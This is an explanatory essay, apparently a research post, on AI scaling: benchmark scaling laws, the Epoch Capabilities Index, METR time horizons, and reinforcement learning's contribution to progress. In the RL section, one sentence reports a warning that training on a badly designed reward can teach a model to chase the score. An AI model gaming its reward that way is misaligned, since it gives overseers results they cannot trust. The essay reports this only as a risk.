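Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the paper first rescales the score so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. Loss is also the negative logarithm of a probability, so this is the 2020 power law with the chance of a correct answer in place of the chance of a correct token. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute would halve −ln Q, so accuracy that started at 2% would rise to 14%, 37%, 61% and then 78%.

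Krajewski and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than the usual method of predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the errors of the two steps compound.

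This is good evidence, but it comes from small training runs and a short extrapolation. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of Chinchilla's compute. OpenAI had extrapolated much further in 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

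Developers also train their products further after pretraining, in many different ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after this further training. They combined about 5,000 existing model evaluations with about 2,000 new ones, mostly of models with downloadable weights, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted the S-shaped formula to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute and called this line a capability boundary. They chose a high percentile because many people fine-tune the same base model, some of them badly, and avoided the maximum because the data contain outliers.

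They then checked whether a boundary still holds for the next generation of models. They split the older models into four periods, ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would score on or below the old boundary. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, more newer models than expected scored above the boundary, so the attainable score at the same compute had risen. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

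At 10²⁴ FLOP, attainable scores ranged from 83% on IFEval to 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 54% on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger base models quite often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best score after further training rose much more consistently with compute. That fits the idea that pretraining compute limits how well a model can score, and later training brings it closer to that limit.

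Taking compute into account improved the predictions modestly. The S-shaped line missed the intended share of newer models by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The relation between compute and scores held fairly steady from one period to the next, but the test covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it doesn't show whether the S-shaped line can predict the score of a model larger than any before it.

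The best-known evidence for larger models is a chart in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Below that level, most models struggled to beat random guessing, and some did worse because they misinterpreted the question format. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

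These figures probably overstate the effect of compute, because developers also improved their methods over the same years. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same compute. The chart also lacks many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Its evidence is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which is where people disagree about scaling.

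### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

In the worked example above, one test separates models well over only two or three orders of magnitude of compute. Tracking progress for longer requires combining several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the original version of the index.

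Epoch AI starts by collecting scores from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends say little about how good a model is. The method then gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula that connects them is another S-curve:

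expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

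A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, the fit can compare A with C through B, even though A and C have no test in common. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend in ECI over time comes from the scores.

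The method assumes that one number can summarise a model, so a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field. Older models' ECI values can also change when new results are added. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores or train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI's own test runs help with selective reporting, but they do much less to address training for particular benchmarks.

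### How METR measures time horizons

An ECI of 150 means nothing on its own. METR uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a human professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, go through the procedure for the version with 228 tasks, most of them related to software. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on the tasks repeatedly, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve for each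 model that links the chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α / β. If α = 6 and β = 1, with t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks, and its 80% horizon is only about 25 minutes.

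A time horizon of two hours means that an AI has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI itself needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure is often misread as how long the AI works.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of its test suite that METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or more, so its estimates of time horizons become less precise as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 20 hours.

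Nguyen and Fithian also question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models moved through the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at about 30. So the early part of METR's curve may overstate progress, and the growth since then is more impressive. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, found a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so the flat range could be specific to METR's tasks.

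The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One would expect this if METR's human times were all too long or too short by a similar factor, which would shift every model's horizon together. But if METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data.

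The 80% horizons are in more doubt. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and METR's curve describes a typical one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap may come from the statistical problem, and some from real work being less tidy than automatically scored tasks. Either way, the time horizon is better for judging how fast models are improving than for deciding what work to give them.

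METR now also publishes the METR Capability Index (MCI). Like ECI, it scores ability on an index instead of in hours, but it is based on METR's own evaluations, which focus on skills relevant to AI research and development.

### What compute explains on these scales

Data published by Epoch AI make it possible to set both measures beside estimates of training compute:

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | ECI | 50% time horizon |
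|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 | 27 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 110 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are the fairest comparison, since OpenAI released both in the same month. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute, scored ten points higher on the ECI and has a time horizon three times as long. Across companies and years, more compute does not consistently go with better results. DeepSeek-R1 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and has five times its time horizon, and xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times GPT-5's compute and did slightly worse. The compute estimates are rough (GPT-5's could be three times too high or too low), but not rough enough to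 account for the contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the highest ECI rose between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that had set a new record. The lines fit best with a break in April 2024, with ECI rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The date of the break is uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and Epoch AI did not check whether one smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by less, about 40%, from October 2024.

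A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best-fitting curve for all three gave reasoning models a separate line, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. An index built from WeirdML showed no speed-up. This may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

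The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread started in 2024, adds that the break in the record ECI came mostly from OpenAI's models. Progress at other companies did not speed up at the same time, and Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. This pattern suggests that the speedup came from a new training method spreading from one developer to the next rather than from the whole industry buying more chips.

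The speed-up is mixed evidence for the scaling hypothesis. It came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, so larger pretraining runs cannot have been the main cause, but the new methods also used a great deal of compute.

The pace has held since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months in November 2026, or a tenfold increase a year. *BRIDGE* estimated about six months in February, or a fourfold increase a year. ECI gives a figure close to METR's. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 15.5 points a year would mean a doubling about every 3.9 months.

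METR's November update also included longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are too few to support a general claim, but the results are consistent with Epoch AI's warning that its three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A tenfold yearly gain on such tasks does not measure progress in choosing a research direction.

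### Loss and ability came apart in 2026

ECI and MCI show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss in February 2026. If lower loss brings broader ability, we would expect them to show at least some sign of it.

Two older OpenAI models, neither of them a reasoning model, give a rough idea of how large the effect should have been. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and an ECI about 7 points higher. At that rate, the 2026 fall in loss of 0.156 a year would by itself add about 40 ECI points a year, compared with a trend of 15. One pair of models is far too little to establish the rate, but even a third of that rate would nearly double the pace of progress if everything else continued as before.

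However, models with practically the same loss can have different benchmark scores. For example, o3's ECI is 17 points higher than GPT-4o's. Techkoll reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made the broader point that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as ECI but hardly changed the loss.

In a research note published on December 5, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR offered a tentative explanation along these lines. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher with no change in its loss, and both ECI and MCI let models write a lot before they answer. OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance of the two skills. METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

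The explanation easily accounts for the years before 2026, when scores rose while the loss stayed flat. For 2026, when the loss fell fast but the total stayed on trend, it also requires gains from the use of output tokens to have slowed at about the same time. That could have happened if OpenAI moved people and computers from later training to pretraining, but so far there is no direct evidence that it did.

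One result from small models suggests the opposite. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on programming problems, models trained with more compute gained more from each increase in the number of attempts. If long reasoning works similarly, better pretraining should make extra output more valuable, and the 2026 break should have shown up more clearly in the scores. However, repeated attempts use tokens differently from one long chain of reasoning, and these were base models far smaller than OpenAI's.

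Simpler explanations are possible. ECI's main trend follows the best model from any company, so a jump at OpenAI would be hard to see whenever a competitor led. Measurement has also become less precise, as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shows, so noise could hide a change of pace that lasted less than a year. And if Ord is right that the fall in loss is partly specific to code, the indices should show less of it.

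Researchers could help decide between these explanations by allowing every OpenAI model since GPT-4 the same small number of tokens per question. If the scores turned sharply upwards in early 2026, that would strongly support METR's idea. If they stayed on trend, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code would look less important for general ability. Outsiders could run only part of this test because OpenAI has withdrawn some of the older models, but the company could run all of it.

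## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

RL and longer reasoning drove most of OpenAI's progress in the years when its pretraining loss was nearly flat. Both use a great deal of compute, and researchers have found fairly regular curves for each, but those curves cover a much smaller range than the pretraining laws and they level off. Longer reasoning also makes every question a user asks more expensive to answer.

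### How RL on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this easily by comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program on a set of tests. OpenAI began training its base models on such problems around 2023 or 2024, according to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside attempt by AI Futures Project to work out how the company's models are related.

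Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 separate attempts at each one, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of final solution. A program marks every attempt. The basic algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

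advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make tokens in correct attempts more probable and tokens in wrong attempts less probable, while limiting any one token's influence.

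If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason it depends on good pretraining.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat habits that led to correct answers, such as checking a result or starting again with another method. Humans don't have to show the model how to reason.

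### Nearly the same loss, very different scores

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of what this training can do. The table shows the loss of each model's base model and the model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. Losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
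| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from Anthropic's index, which outsiders cannot recompute. On the public ECI, the gap is still 17 points. By the index's formula, a 17-point gain would raise a model's score on the WeirdML tasks from 20% to about 49%. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, where scores respond more sharply to ability, the same gain would raise it from 20% to about 90%.

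Kaplan uses these figures to argue that large-scale RL raised capability while hardly changing the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum.

Part of this is true by definition. The charts show the base model's loss, which a developer can measure before RL begins, so RL could not have changed it. The comparison does show how much more OpenAI could get from what was probably the same base model.

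Measuring loss after RL would not resolve the difficulty, because predicting text and solving problems are different goals. Suppose that, for some type of problem, people's written solutions use a laborious method 90% of the time and a clever one 10%. The model succeeds in 10% of its attempts with the laborious method and 80% with the clever one. A perfect predictor would use the methods in the same proportions as people and solve 17% of the problems. If RL raised the share of the clever method to 90%, the model would solve 73%. But its average loss on the choice of method in human text would rise from 0.33 to 2.08, because it would now assign only 10% probability to the method people usually choose.

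Longer reasoning does not change the loss, because a loss test measures how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text without reasoning first. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

In the example above, the model could already use the clever method before RL but used it too rarely. If all gains from RL were like this, pretraining would still set the limit on what a model can do. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises Pass@1 and lowers Pass@1024, the model has become more reliable but solves a narrower range of problems.

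RL can raise a model's Pass@1 while lowering its Pass@1024. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average Pass@1 is 15.5%, and its Pass@1024 is nearly 100% because it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% and Pass@1024 falls to 50%.

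In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and looked for this pattern. It was the most common result, especially in mathematics, but there were exceptions on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, for example, RL raised the Qwen model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

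They also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. With equal numbers of answers, the base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question and the RL model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL answers used a faster binary search. This does not prove that the strategy was new to the model, since the base model might have used it if it had given a hundred answers. But a strategy that appears only once in a hundred answers is of little practical use.

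The gains did not spread evenly to other subjects. Training on mathematics problems reliably improved mathematics, but on many other tasks it made one of the two models better and the other worse. Adding programming problems improved programming but not every other task. In pretraining, by contrast, Chinchilla's better use of compute improved results in 51 of 57 exam subjects.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the leading models. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps on one or two kinds of problem, whereas Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are tasks with their own automatic scoring. More variety should broaden the gains, but it also creates more chances for mistakes. Kaplan warns that intense training on even one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score.

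### Does RL have a scaling law?

When it released o3, OpenAI said that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that the company had increased both training compute and reasoning by another order of magnitude. On AECI, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. o1 had scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run had added ten points.

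Developers could at first increase RL tenfold without adding much to total training compute, because they were using so little RL. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by only about a third. A developer starting from that share could increase RL 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five, and RL could no longer grow much faster than total compute.

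Khatri and colleagues made the most thorough public attempt to find an RL scaling law, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained models on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and found that the pass rate R on those 1,000 followed this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A the ceiling, C the RL compute, C_mid the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. It is the same S-curve that describes benchmark scores against pretraining compute. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61. With that ceiling and some made-up values for the rest (R₀ = 0.20, B = 1, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours), the curve gives:

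| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.8% | |
| 10,000 | 47.3% | 20.5 points |
| 100,000 | 59.0% | 11.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60.8% | 1.8 points |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These extrapolations are still short, reaching only two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas the 2020 law for pretraining loss held over eight orders of magnitude.

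The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them had been assigning slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Many other popular adjustments affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with a small amount of compute turned out worse with a large amount, which is a problem for academic groups that can afford only small experiments.

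The ceiling also depends on the model that goes into RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ScaleRL, reports that the larger model matched and then surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted A for one model trained repeatedly on the same problems, so it should not be read as the limit of RL in general. A developer near the ceiling can switch to a better base model or write harder problems. Both take additional resources, which the curve does not estimate.

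Other studies examine how to divide compute in RL, as the Chinchilla work did for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that with few training steps, it is best to spread attempts over many problems. The best number of attempts at each problem grows with more steps but eventually levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems. These rules held only for stable training recipes. Cheng and colleagues also found that fitted RL curves predict later training better for some training mixtures and test subjects than for others.

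Together, these studies show that RL can be predictable within a well-tuned setup. The pretraining laws were so useful for planning because they held across several generations of models, and nobody has publicly shown that an RL law does the same.

### Toby Ord's objection and the cost of thinking longer

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to train frontier models, and that much of reasoning models' apparent gain comes from spending more compute on each answer.

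RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, an attempt can run to 14,336 tokens, and the right-or-wrong mark at the end carries at most one bit. During pretraining, every token comes with its own correct answer. At a loss of 0.9, roughly that of GPT-4o, the model receives about 1.3 bits per token, or over 18,000 bits for a text of the same length. This comparison exaggerates RL's disadvantage, because most of the pretraining bits are noise or useless facts, while the single RL bit is about success at the task itself. The disadvantage is still large, and it grows as tasks get longer.

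The second half of Ord's argument compares the compute a model spends on answers with the compute spent on pretraining. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on one, so the two totals are equal once the model has written three tokens for every training token. For a model like Chinchilla, that happens at 4.2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 billion answers of 500 tokens each. If the model reasons at length and uses 5,000 tokens per answer, it happens after 840 million answers.

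A developer can spread the cost of a training run over all its users, so the cost per answer shrinks as more people use the model. The cost of extra reasoning, however, recurs with every task. Ord has also argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a human worker. If each further gain in accuracy needs several times more reasoning, a model may be able to do a job long before anyone would want to pay for it. Falling prices would shorten that delay. If the cost of a given level of performance fell tenfold in a year, work that had needed ten times the usual budget would fit within it a year later.

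Critics have made two replies to Ord. One is that inference compute can help train later models, so developers need not keep using as much of it. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep only the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. That model may then find the answer with much less reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this as a comparison with RL. They fine-tuned their two models on 40,000 checked mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model got worse in many other areas but beat the RL versions on graduate-level science questions. Gemma, from a different model family, got worse on every type of task outside mathematics. Recycling solutions can work, but a model may forget much of what it could do before, especially if the solutions come from a very different model.

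The other reply is that public comparisons cannot separate the causes. Two released models may differ in their base model, later training and test settings. The effects of RL and long reasoning are also hard to separate even in principle, because RL makes a model good at using a long chain of thought. Dividing the credit fairly would require testing versions from several stages of RL, each with the same range of token budgets.

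Ord seems right about the high cost and the small gain from each attempt. The argument that progress must slow is weaker, because it assumes that the tasks, the base models and the price of compute change less than they have so far.

### Agents that improve as they work

Reasoning runs longest when an agent works on one task for hours, trying things out and reacting to the results. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measured this on 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software, optimisation and formal mathematics. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. They could run their own tests and submit work to a separate judge, which scored it against hidden criteria and returned feedback.

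Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far, S, rose with time t along another S-curve:

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

This is the ScaleRL curve with time in place of compute and a starting score of zero. If the steepness β were 0.5, an agent would reach 50% of its ceiling after t_mid, 76% after ten times as long and 91% after a hundred times as long. The researchers call this learning, although the models' parameters stay the same and the agent stores everything it has found out in its context and files. Continuing from earlier work gave better results than restarting, so the gains did not come only from having more tries.

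The fit has an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden breakthroughs of single runs. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. Forecasting is a better test. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point, though that is less than a doubling of the time. Hours are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a model that generates tokens faster gets more done in the same time.

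*EdgeBench* also found that newer models improve faster while they work, and that this speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025. If that continues, long tasks should cost less even at constant prices per token, because agents will need less time to reach the same result.

### How much of the progress is this?

Ivanov estimates that open models at a fixed pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best open models did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models.

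The 52% covers everything that improves a model without lowering the loss of its base model, including RL, longer reasoning, better fine-tuning examples and any training aimed at particular benchmarks. The estimate uses only 18 months of releases. Restricting the data to a single developer could shift it noticeably, though it stayed within the error bars. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the figure leaves out the gain from moving from ordinary models to reasoning models.

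That jump was large at the closed companies. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points at practically the same loss, or 24 points a year. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year. These rates probably overstate the normal pace because they cover the period when each company first adopted the new training.

Epoch AI offers a cruder check. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. If scores would have risen at the slower rate without reasoning, then reasoning accounts for a little over half of the progress. The agreement with Ivanov is encouraging but partly luck, because developers have put less effort into models without reasoning, and this may have slowed those models' progress.

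### An extension on different terms

RL uses training compute and has produced more capable systems, so its gains support the everyday version of the scaling hypothesis, but not the idea that made GPT-3 so striking, that a bigger and better text predictor would acquire each new skill by itself. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 by choosing tasks, building automatic checks and working out a training recipe. Read strictly, the hypothesis does not cover inference compute, because a model that reasons for longer has had no more training.

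Pretraining is also still necessary, because RL depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. A company that stopped improving its base models would have to rely on new RL tasks alone to extend what its models can do.

The slope of the capability indices should show whether RL is a lasting second source of progress or a one-off boost. A one-off boost would fade as RL took up more of the budget and developers ran short of good tasks, and progress would slow towards the 6 points a year of models that do not reason. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each sped up once and have risen along a roughly straight line since. Two years after o1, there is no sign of a return to the slower pace. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in the second of those years, which could be hiding a slowdown in what RL contributes.

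## How much of the progress comes from compute rather than better methods?

Rising capability indices and falling losses don't show how much of the gain came from larger training budgets and how much from using compute better. According to the most detailed public estimates, compute accounts for most of the progress of the leading models up to early 2025, while better methods account for most of the progress of small, cheap ones. Some of the progress depended on both, because several important methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

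### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms. To put it on the same scale as larger budgets, researchers use a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

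*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. It then extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods and finds that matching the 2026 model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP.

Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold. The budget grew threefold, so the newer methods account for the remaining factor of 3.3. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the gain are calculated from their logarithms. Compute accounts for log 3 / log 10, or 48%, and the methods account for the other 52%.

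### Why outsiders struggle to measure the split

The company in this example knows its own budgets and scaling curves. Outsiders mostly work from lists of released models, with a score, a release date and an estimate of compute for each. A new flagship model usually combines a larger budget, better data and newer methods, so these lists seldom include the models needed to separate those effects, such as one trained with the newest methods on an old budget. Developers of closed models also rarely publish their compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

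Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of how fast methods improve. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute (nearer an eighth by the estimates given earlier). If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

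Statistical models that use many releases avoid such results but need strong assumptions. They often assume that all companies have equally good methods at a given time. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest budgets, the model can misattribute the effect of one to the other. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that true progress could be up to nine times slower than one such model estimated.

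Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better architecture. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Average scores on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, a larger difference than the paper's new architectural component produced. Accounts based on internal data also differ on the role of compute. METR found that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, while Google DeepMind attributed one above-trend model to more compute and organisational investment.

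### Estimates from released models

Much later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency improved about 22,000 times, while training compute grew about ten million times. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 62% of the combined gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the halving time as one of four estimates of how fast efficiency improves.

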